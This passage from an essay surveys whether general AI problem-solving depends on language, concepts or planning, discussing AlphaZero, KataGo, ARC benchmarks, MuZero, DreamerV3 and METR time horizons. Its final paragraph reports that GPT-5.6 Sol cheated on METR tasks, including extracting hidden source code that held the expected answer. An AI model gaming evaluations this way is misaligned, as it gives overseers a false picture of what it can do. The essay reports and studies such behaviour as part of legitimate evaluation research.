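But most well-known video generators take written instructions and learn from clips with captions. If the instruction was "a glass falls off a table and smashes", the person who wrote it did the reasoning, and the model only had to draw the result. Even if the instruction was just "continue", the model may have learned from its training captions which events belong together. Rothschild notes that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, relies on a language model. So an impressive clip from such a system isn't evidence against his view.

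*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva et al., 2025) makes a more careful comparison but has the same problem. It adapted a video model and a language model to the same visual tasks, including ARC puzzles, and found that the video model generally needed fewer examples. This suggests that models learn something about space and change from video that they learn poorly from text. It doesn't show that a model could have learned this without language, unless the video model's earlier training included no captions.

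For a clean test, developers would have to train a model on video without captions or help from a language model. They would also have to remove speech, subtitles and perhaps street signs, since the model might learn some English from these. The test clips should show events that are unlikely to be in the training data. A model that has watched thousands of glasses break could continue a similar clip from memory, but it would have to reason about a clip in which the glass is tied to the table leg with string.

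### Money, data and effort

Language-free systems may be narrow because nobody has tried hard enough to make them general. Companies have spent enormous sums on language models, and the internet supplied trillions of words on almost every subject. No comparable collection exists for useful robot actions, for example. Game-playing networks usually train on one game or a few similar ones, so it is not surprising that they learn nothing about everyday objects.

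Rothschild denies that this is the whole explanation. He points out that nobody has built a system that learns new games as fast as people do, although playing video games is a major area of commercial research, and that video prediction is also actively researched. His reply has some force, but it shows only that people have worked on language-free AI, not that they have put as much into making it general as they have into language models. The same doubt applies to Tufa Labs' change of method. The team could download a language model that someone else had trained at great expense, but there was probably no comparable model available that had learned from thousands of different games without text.

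The design of the networks can't fully explain why language models become general reasoners. Lupyan and colleagues point out that transformers can also classify images or simulate how a chick's vision develops, but these systems don't become general reasoners, so the training data must matter a great deal. But text differs from images in being compact, covering nearly every subject, and containing a vast amount of knowledge that people have already worked out. Rothschild concedes that a language model can't learn a language separately from the information that people have expressed in it, so the models' generality might come mostly from that knowledge.

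Learning from text can teach a network something useful for tasks that don't involve language. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu and colleagues took a network trained on text, left most of its weights fixed, and adjusted the rest for tasks such as classifying images and proteins. It did better than a network whose fixed weights were random. Rothermel and colleagues (2021) then found that fixing the weights had appeared to help because the training settings were poorly chosen. But learning from text first still helped, or at least did no harm, when they adjusted the whole network afterwards.

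Other data can do this too. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained networks on music or program code, then tested them on Spanish after adjusting only how they represented words. These networks predicted Spanish better than networks first trained on random sequences. Li and Webb also found that networks could learn variables from arbitrary tokens, provided the training data were varied enough. Perhaps rich structure is what matters, and language is just the most plentiful source of it.

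The evidence from vision is mixed. Lupyan and colleagues cite work in which adding language to the training of image networks made their representations much more like people's. But in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained vision networks on the same web images with and without captions, and the networks trained without captions eventually did as well at helping to answer questions about pictures. A language model still had to produce the answers, so although the experiment shows that learning to see doesn't require captions, it doesn't show that the whole system could do without language.

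None of these experiments compares two systems that might both have become general, so none is the test Lupyan and colleagues want, which would compare networks trained with and without language. Lupyan and colleagues predict that networks trained without language could match animals but would struggle to understand other minds, draw analogies and learn the wide range of skills that people learn for reasons other than survival.

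Such a test could use a simulated world full of objects, tools and characters with aims. One network would learn from videos of this world, and an identical one from English descriptions of the same events, using the same computing power. A third would learn from descriptions in an invented code, with entries such as `17 takes 4 from 9`, except that an arbitrary number would also replace "takes". All three would then have to learn new games set in the simulated world. If the English and the code worked equally well and the video much worse, the advantage would come from compact description rather than from natural language. If English beat the code, that would support Lupyan and colleagues' view that human vocabularies contain especially useful distinctions. The designers would have to take care not to copy the distinctions of English into the code.

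### LeCun's case for learning from the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks the AI industry is wrong to prioritize language models. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he thinks they are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which builds world models, systems that predict how a situation will change, including in response to their own actions.

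In October 2026, LeCun contrasted systems that understand the real world with "systems that understand language, which turns out to be easy". In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he supports this contrast by saying that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without being trained for the task, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He thinks language models do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the world is much less predictable.

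LeCun and Rothschild agree that video is far harder to predict than text. Rothschild thinks this is why general reasoning has needed language, while LeCun takes it as a reason to stop predicting every detail. AMI Labs uses a joint embedding predictive architecture, which turns video into an internal summary and predicts the next summary instead of the next image. If this works, the network will learn for itself which details to leave out, a choice that a person makes for a language model by writing a sentence such as "your bicycle has been stolen." LeCun and Rothschild disagree about whether a network can learn this when nobody has put the important details into words.

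GPT-6 Astra's results weaken LeCun's case somewhat. To do well in an unfamiliar game, a player has to predict the effects of its actions, which is the ability he says language models lack. But a game on a 64-by-64 grid is far more predictable than a kitchen, and success at it doesn't show that Astra could find a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

LeCun's examples are also better evidence that language is not sufficient than that it is not necessary. If a language model can't control a robot until engineers train it on years of video and practice, then text alone was not enough. This leaves open whether video and practice would have been enough without text. The 10-year-old and the teenager don't help answer this, because both can talk, and the teenager probably has an instructor. Crows and cats would be better examples, since they cope with the physical world without language.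 But evolution prepared their brains over a very long time, and no engineer can give a machine that much experience.

LeCun and Rothschild could both be right. A household robot might need a world model to carry a full cup across a room, and language to work out why its owner is upset that it threw away an old letter. Tufa Labs credits the Duck's success partly to a language model that can also take in images, which points to such a mixture. If AMI Labs trained a robot on video and practice alone and it learned many kinds of unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a person, Rothschild's claim would be false. If the robot handled objects well but did other tasks poorly until its designers added captions, LeCun would be right that text is not enough, and there would still be no counterexample to Rothschild's claim.

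## Does general problem-solving depend on concepts?

LeCun hopes that a network can learn for itself which details of a situation matter. A network that did this would have to treat many different situations as cases of the same thing, and could naturally be described as having formed concepts. So a general problem-solver may need concepts even if it doesn't need language. Whether it needs concepts depends on how much a system must be able to do with an idea before the idea counts as a concept.

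### What it takes to have a concept

Gareth Evans proposed a strict test, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. A child who can think that the dog is wet and that the sofa is soft must be able to think that the dog is soft, even if she doesn't believe it. If she could think of softness only in connection with sofas, she would not have a separate concept of softness, just an undivided thought about soft sofas. Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity is similar, but they offered it as a fact about minds that a theory should explain, whereas many philosophers use Evans's constraint to decide what counts as a concept.

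People may not meet the generality constraint if it covers every combination of concepts, since it is hard to say what anyone would be thinking if they thought the number seven was jealous. Evans restricted the constraint to properties that can sensibly be applied to the thing in question. *The generality of particular thought* rejects the strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

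Elisabeth Camp also proposed a weaker test, in which a thinker has concepts to the degree that it can recombine its ideas widely and use them when nothing in front of it prompts them. A chimpanzee that carries a stone to a nut tree it can't yet see would have concepts to some degree, even if it never combines them as freely as a person does. Carruthers (2012) goes further, arguing that the versions of the constraint worth accepting support the view that even invertebrates have genuine concepts.

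AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, shows how the tests differ. It has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search that explores how the game might continue. Suppose it can represent that a knight is pinned (unable to move without exposing a more valuable piece) and that a rook is undefended. By Evans's test, it must also be able to represent that the knight is undefended, even in positions unlike any it has encountered. It doesn't have to represent a jealous rook, because it has no concept of jealousy to combine with rooks. AlphaZero could therefore pass this test while being limited to chess, but it would fail if it couldn't recombine the pieces and properties it can already represent.

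AlphaZero partly meets Camp's test because it combines features in new ways and considers positions that are not yet on the board. It meets the test less fully than a person does because it only considers positions that could follow from the current one, whereas a person can invent a position without a game in front of them. By Camp's test, AlphaZero would have concepts to a modest degree even if it had a few gaps, but a single gap would be enough for it to fail Evans's test.

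### McDowell and Dreyfus on skill

John McDowell holds that concepts pervade human perception and skilled action. A chess player who moves a threatened knight may say nothing to herself, but she knows what she is doing and can usually explain it if asked. McDowell takes this to mean that she was already using her conceptual abilities when she made the move.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher best known for criticising early AI, thought this described beginners better than experts. A beginner at chess applies rules, such as one about how many pawns a rook is worth. A grandmaster with only seconds for each move sees what to do and does it. According to Dreyfus, thinking can even make an expert perform worse. He gave the example of the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who threw well when he had to react at once but badly when he had time to think.

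Knoblauch's trouble shows that paying attention to a skill can spoil it. McDowell never claimed that experts pay attention to their concepts, so this doesn't refute him. But the player's explanation is weak evidence for his view, because she might have worked out the reason after making the move.

The two philosophers also seem to use "concept" in a demanding sense. McDowell connects concepts with the ability to give reasons, which requires language. AlphaZero can't give reasons, so in this sense it has no concepts, and its victories over the best players show that great skill doesn't require them. But if a concept is only a reusable unit that sorts things into kinds, a lightning chess player might use hundreds of concepts without reflecting on any of them. To find out, we would have to examine the player's internal processing, which is much easier with AlphaZero than with a grandmaster.

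### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. They needed concepts a computer could calculate exactly, so they expressed each one as a function. For example, one function gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 such functions and took others from Stockfish, a conventional chess program.

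The researchers then took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the activity in each layer of the network. For each concept, they trained a probe, a simple formula that computes a weighted sum of the units' activity. If a probe can predict from this activity whether a player has both bishops, even in positions it wasn't trained on, then the activity contains that information in an accessible form. To check that the information wasn't just as accessible in the board itself, they also tried probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights.

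Probes worked for many of the concepts, at least in part. For many of these concepts, the probes were inaccurate until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. Their accuracy usually rose through the first 10 or so of the network's 20 layers and then stayed about the same. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may choose moves or compute features they didn't test for. For some concepts, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, the probes became less accurate again as AlphaZero got stronger.

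In the 12 positions where a probe most overestimated White's score compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the position as it stands, so the network had probably taken the coming capture into account.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. The activity might only be correlated with having two bishops. Still, it would be surprising if training by self-play had made so many human concepts easier to detect in the network's activity, but the network used none of them to play.

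### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people lacked. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for a list of weights, *v*, that satisfied

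$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step *t*. Here *z*<sup>+</sup> is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*<sup>−</sup> is its activity along a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding up the results. The inequality requires that whatever *v* measures is at least as strong in the line AlphaZero chose. The researchers favoured lists that gave most units a weight of zero, so that each would pick out one thing and not a jumble.

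Most lists of weights found this way could be useless, so Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI program learn such positions faster and if it seemed to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In one position illustrating a concept that passed both tests, most players would keep attacking the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

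Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They looked for the best moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. They found more of AlphaZero's moves after the teaching than before it. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle, but the grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans. Nobody gave them a definition in words, and Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

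AlphaZero shows that a system that never learned a language can form ideas that work in many chess positions, and some of these ideas are useful to people. But Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps an agent solve a task, and they discarded everything that didn't help, so their results don't show that AlphaZero needed concepts to play well.

### Go programs and the ring

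In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a connected group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it. Beginners can learn this rule in a few minutes. KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far better than any human player, so one would expect it to have mastered the idea of a connected group.

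Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. The second program learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group and then surround it. KataGo failed to protect the group until it was too late. The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions before each move. One of the researchers learned to play the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

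KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version, which was making 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attacker to the training. Another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, then won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move. The extra training helped, since these win rates were lower than against versions without it. But KataGo seems to have learned to deal with particular rings, not with rings in general.

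The comparison with people is slightly unfair, because no human champion faces an opponent who has practised against an exact copy of the champion's brain. But the weaknesses such an opponent found would probably be subtle, and these positions are easy for a human to play correctly.

KataGo has the kind of gap that Evans's constraint rules out. It can represent many groups as being in danger, and it can presumably represent a group as a ring, but it can't reliably represent that the ring is in danger. By Evans's test, it lacks at least one of these concepts, while by Camp's, it has the concept of a group in danger to a considerable degree. Both descriptions fit the same facts and lead to the same predictions about its play. Either way, a system can be better than any human at something very difficult while relying on an idea that fails in unfamiliar cases. General problem-solving might require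 more robust concepts, because a general problem-solver meets unfamiliar cases all the time.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tests whether AI systems that solve abstract puzzles have grasped the ideas behind them. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell presented puzzles similar to Chollet's ARC but easier, grouped by 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each. A solver may get one of the ten right by finding a trick, but one that solves all ten probably understands the concept. In 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* concluded that GPT-4 had not developed robust abstraction at a human level.

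Models that reason at length before answering do much better. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore also asked models to state the rule they had found. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This worked for all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the colours that appeared least often and chose the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to be right.

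The table shows how often each solver got the test grid right, and what kind of rule it gave for those correct answers. The models received the grids as numbers and could run Python programs, while people saw pictures.

| Solver | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
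| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Of the people who stated a clear rule, 91 per cent gave the intended one. So o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did but relied on the intended rule less often. A model's stated rule might not be how it found the answer, but in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the answer followed from the stated rule.

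Part of the gap may exist because people saw pictures while the models received numbers. People given only the numbers might also notice patterns in them, but nobody has tested this. When the models received pictures, they did far worse, but they often understood more than their answers suggested. For example, o3 got only 29.2 per cent of the answers right but gave the intended rule 40.0 per cent of the time.

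Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits that stand for colours in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@", which leaves the puzzles unchanged. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77.2 to 63.2 per cent and from 80.8 to 67.1 per cent. If a solver reasoned only about objects and colours, changing the symbols wouldn't affect its accuracy. The model may find rows of punctuation harder to read, but it was probably also relying on patterns it had learned from numbered grids in its training data.

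The intended rules also worked better. The published percentages imply that o3 answered correctly about 96 per cent of the time when it gave the intended rule, but only about 55 per cent of the time when it gave an unintended rule that fitted the examples. The puzzles' designers used the intended rule to decide which answers were correct, so this gap is not direct evidence that better concepts lead to better generalisation. Gemini's rule about size and colour numbers, for example, fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did, and failed only because the designers had a different rule in mind. The result shows that sharing the designers' concepts helps in solving their puzzles. The natural world has no designer whose concepts one has to guess, though some rules may still work better there than others.

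### Newer models and harder tests

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether newer models could use each puzzle's rule in five ways. The model had to write a program that applied the rule, judge whether five new examples followed it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an answer to a possible starting grid. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent in the ordinary way. Gemini managed all five uses for about 58 per cent of the puzzles, and Claude for 37.6 per cent. Kimi K2.5 managed all five for 38.6 per cent, slightly more than Claude, although it had solved far fewer puzzles in the ordinary way.

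The researchers also made 50 new puzzles, which the models can't have seen in training. None of the five models managed all five uses for more than 8 per cent of these puzzles. The models were especially bad at spotting plausible mistakes people had made, and accepted 47 to 71 per cent of them as correct.

These scores exaggerate the failure somewhat. A solver with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of five independent tasks would succeed at all five only 59 per cent of the time. The models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and Beger and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the five uses. They also report that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. But each task began in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and may have chosen a different rule the second time. And if a program is correct and a later answer is wrong,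 the two will almost always disagree. The finding still matters, because a person who had grasped a simple rule would probably find the same rule again.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found similar unreliability in models whose weights are public. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, about the 16 ConceptARC concepts. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten for only 23 per cent. It got 83 per cent of grids right for puzzles about centres, but 36 per cent for "same and different" and 33 per cent for counting.

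They also trained VARC, a small network with about 18 million weights and no language, only on the example grids. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6 per cent of the test grids right. With 24 examples, it got 77.4 per cent right and solved all ten grids for 58.3 per cent of the puzzles. This was better than any of the language models, but they had seen only three examples. So VARC could learn these rules reliably without words, although, like TRM, it had to train on each puzzle first.

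Mondorf and colleagues then looked at how the networks represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations even when they looked different and belonged to different concepts. In a middle layer of Qwen3.5-27B, a puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The same comparison using the 16 human concepts gave 64.5 per cent. In VARC, the figures were 86 per cent for operations and 71 per cent for concepts. These networks seem to group puzzles more by operation than by concepts such as "inside and outside".

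Stronger models have come out since these tests, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They do much better on ordinary ARC puzzles, so they may well be more reliable on these tests too. If they are, Mitchell's group would have good reason to say that the new models have the concepts the old ones lacked.

### Is the claim true by definition?

Using such results to show that general intelligence needs concepts is close to circular. Researchers conclude that a model lacks the concept if it fails on new grids, and that it has the concept if it succeeds with every new grid and every use of the rule. "Having the concept" then largely means generalising well, so the claim that a general problem-solver needs concepts becomes the claim that a system that does well on unfamiliar problems must be able to do well on them. This is true, but it doesn't help an engineer build such a system.

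Evans's constraint leads to a similar result. Under it, something is a concept only if the thinker can apply it to everything else it can think about, and that ability is already a kind of generality. Camp's version makes this a matter of degree, so that a system has concepts roughly to the extent that it can use what it knows in new combinations.

The claim that general problem-solving depends on concepts is informative only if we can identify concepts without looking at how well the system generalises. If a concept is just a part of a system that does the same job in many different problems, then a system could in principle be general without concepts. CompressARC starts afresh with every puzzle, and a vastly faster version of it might solve almost anything, though it might still form reusable parts while working on a single puzzle. An unimaginably large table could also list the right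 response to every situation that would ever come up.

There are a million ways to combine a thousand objects with a thousand properties. Learning each combination separately would be impractical because a system would need experience of them all. A system with reusable parts could learn just two thousand, one for each object and each property. This is a good argument that a general system needs concepts in practice, in the sense that it must reuse much of what it learns. It doesn't show that the reusable parts must correspond to human words, or that the system must be able to combine them in every possible way. AlphaZero formed reusable parts without learning a language.

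The experiments support this more modest claim only indirectly. Mondorf and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that the networks use the groupings found in them. They suggest editing a network's representation of a puzzle, much as McCoy and colleagues edited GPT-OSS's representations of sums, to see whether it then carries out a different operation. Researchers could also train many networks on the same puzzles, measure how much each one reuses its parts, and then give them unfamiliar puzzles. If the networks that reused more did consistently better, and disabling a shared part damaged performance on all the puzzles that needed it, this would be evidence that generality depends on concepts. If networks with little reuse did just as well, the claim would be false.

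## Can an AI system plan without language?

Planning means choosing actions by working out in advance what they would lead to. AlphaZero does this in chess, but its designers gave it the rules, so it could always calculate which position a move would produce. Nobody can write down such rules for a kitchen, so a language-free system that plans there has to learn for itself what its actions do.

### How MuZero looks ahead

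Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned three board games and 57 Atari video games without the rules. It consists of three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

MuZero's first function, *h*, turns the observations *o*, such as the screen image, into an internal state *s*, a large array of numbers. The second, *g*, takes a state and a possible action *a* and predicts the immediate reward *r* and the next state. The third, *f*, estimates which actions are promising in a state (*p*) and how much reward will follow (*v*). Because *g* can take its own output as input, MuZero can predict the results of a series of actions without performing any of them.

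Suppose MuZero is playing a maze game and can turn left or right, then left or right again. Left leads to five coins in a dead end, and right leads to one coin with a large hall beyond it. The program multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, so later rewards count for a little less. The total for two moves is the first reward, plus 0.9 times the second, plus 0.81 times the estimated value of the state after that.

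| First move | Reward | Second move | Reward | Value afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | Left | 1 | 2 | 7.52 |
| Left | 5 | Right | 0 | 1 | 5.81 |
| Right | 1 | Left | 4 | 10 | 12.70 |
| Right | 1 | Right | 0 | 3 | 3.43 |

A program that considered only the immediate reward would go left. MuZero goes right, because the best continuation there is worth 12.70.

MuZero can't try every sequence of moves in a real game. An empty Go board allows nearly 130,000 sequences of two moves, and MuZero runs only 800 simulations per move (50 in Atari). Each simulation follows actions that *f* rates highly or that led to good results in earlier simulations, then looks one step further. The more simulations have tried an action, the more likely MuZero is to choose it.

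During training, MuZero adjusts its predicted rewards towards the rewards it received, its predicted values towards how the game turned out, and its predictions of which actions are promising towards the results of its search. Training doesn't require the internal states to resemble the board, so they can leave out anything that doesn't help with these predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent on a scale where human testers score 100 per cent, but it used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play. A version designed to learn from less experience still used 200 million frames per game, or about 1,000 hours of play, and its median score was 731 per cent.

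Search helped less in Atari than in Go. Extra simulations stopped helping at around 100, and MuZero played well even with one, which means choosing moves directly from *f*. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had already learned much of what the search would have found. MuZero learned the predictions that the search uses, but programmers wrote the search itself in a formal language.

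### DreamerV3's imagined practice

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used a learned model differently. Their system, DreamerV3, practices in imaginary futures that its world model generates, each 16 steps long and starting from a situation the system has encountered. One network, the actor, chooses the actions in these futures, and another, the critic, estimates the reward that would come later. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose the actions that turned out well. In the real game, DreamerV3 does what the actor chooses, without searching.

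DreamerV3's best-known achievement is collecting diamonds in Minecraft, a video game set in a randomly generated world. The player starts with nothing and has to gather materials and make better and better tools, obtaining 12 kinds of item in all. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human examples. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, whereas an earlier system that learned from recordings of people needed 720 processors for the same time.

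The result is less impressive as planning than it first appears. The researchers used a version of the game that makes blocks easier to break, and 100 million steps is nearly 1,400 hours of play, while experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes. Finding one at some point in training is also much easier than finding one in every game, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally.

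DreamerV3 also simulates only 0.8 seconds ahead, or 16 steps of a game that runs at 20 steps per second. Its critic estimates the rewards after that, but multiplies them by 0.997 for each step of delay. A reward 50 seconds away therefore counts for about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. DreamerV3 still obtains diamonds because it also receives rewards for earlier items, such as an iron pickaxe. The people who chose those items had already divided the task into steps.

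A successor, Dreamer 4, has the same kind of help, since its designers guide it towards the diamond with a fixed series of prompts, one for each task along the way. It uses ordinary mouse and keyboard controls. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learns from a fixed collection of recorded experience, without playing the game during training. This matters for robots, because a half-trained robot may break things.

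DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including walking robots and Atari games, and outperformed many programs that experts had tuned for particular tasks. Its learning method is therefore general, but an agent that has learned Minecraft can't use what it knows to play Atari. Hafner and colleagues mention building a single world model for many kinds of task as a goal for future research.

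### Planning with photographs

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) got some of this transfer in *V-JEPA 2* by starting with video. LeCun was one of the researchers, and the system uses the architecture he favours. The researchers hid parts of each video and trained a network to predict its own internal summary of the hidden parts from the visible ones. Prediction would become trivial if the network gave every video the same summary. To discourage this, the researchers used a slowly changing copy of the network to produce the summaries it had to predict.

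The researchers used over a million hours of internet video and no captions, so the experiment comes close to the language-free video training that Rothschild's argument requires. But they selected many of the videos for their similarity to collections people had organised by type of action, so human categories had a little influence.

They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. This network predicts how a given arm movement will change the summary. A user sets a goal by giving the system a photograph, such as one of a cup on a plate. The system searches for movements that should bring its summary of the scene closest to its summary of the photograph, makes the first movement, then plans again from a new view of the scene.

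The system worked on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else, without any reward or practice at those tasks. The system planned these actions without language, and what it had learned from watching videos carried over to a robot.

Again, people divided up the longer tasks by giving the system a series of intermediate goals. A photograph is also a poor way to express most goals. It can show where a cup should go, but not that the cup should go wherever a toddler won't knock it over. It also contains details that don't matter, such as the light from the window, and nothing in the picture marks them as unimportant.

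### Language models and the blocks

Researchers have often tested language models' planning with Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks with a hand that holds one at a time. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a problem in which block 3 is on block 1, block 1 is on block 4, and block 2 is on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. Block 3 is already on block 1, but the planner has to separate them to clear block 4. It must take block 3 off block 1 and then block 1 off block 4, put block 2 on block 4, and put block 3 back on block 1.

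Early language models were bad at planning. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and BLOOM did poorly on block-stacking problems with at most five blocks, most of which could be solved in eight steps or fewer. In a preliminary trial, people found the shortest plan 70 per cent of the time. *PlanBench* (2022), which turned such problems into a standard test, found that GPT-4 also failed most of them.

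OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better than earlier models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8 per cent of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems. It solved only 52.8 per cent when the researchers changed the names but kept the logic the same, so that picking up a block became "attack", for example. With random names it solved 37.3 per cent, whereas earlier models had solved none. Its accuracy also dropped quickly on a set of longer problems with the ordinary names.

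*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) compared o1-preview with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that does not use English. Fast Downward solved every disguised problem in about a quarter of a second, while o1-preview took over a minute on average. Changing the names makes no difference to Fast Downward because its search depends only on the possible actions and their effects.

The drop suggests that o1-preview relied partly on familiar text about blocks. But people would also find the problems harder with meaningless names, and o1-preview still solved over a third of them, which takes some ability to plan. These results are two years old. Language models have since become much better at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so they would probably do better on the disguised problems now. However, GPT-5.2 still lost accuracy when researchers changed the symbols in ARC puzzles.

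Fast Downward depends on a formal language. Before the planner can start, someone has to use that language to list every object, every action, and what each action requires and changes. Writing this description is easy for a puzzle with five blocks but very hard for an office.

Hafner and colleagues note that Voyager, a Minecraft agent built on a language model, obtained items about as advanced as DreamerV3's. But Voyager could use scripts that programmers had written for complicated actions in the game. Its language model had to work out what to do next, while the scripts handled much of the movement. DreamerV3 had to learn the movement itself, but rewards for intermediate steps guided it.

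### How long a task can language models manage?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it, and models are usually several times faster. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and has timed skilled people on most of them. It has each model attempt each task six times, then fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer.

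METR's typical long task is like fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Fixing such a program requires planning, but also knowing how to program, so the time horizon doesn't measure planning alone.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that models often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and attributed the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that in May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16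 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR also warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

A model can also raise its score by cheating. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, and that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Cheating like this may well take skilful planning, but the planning is directed at a goal METR didn't intend.

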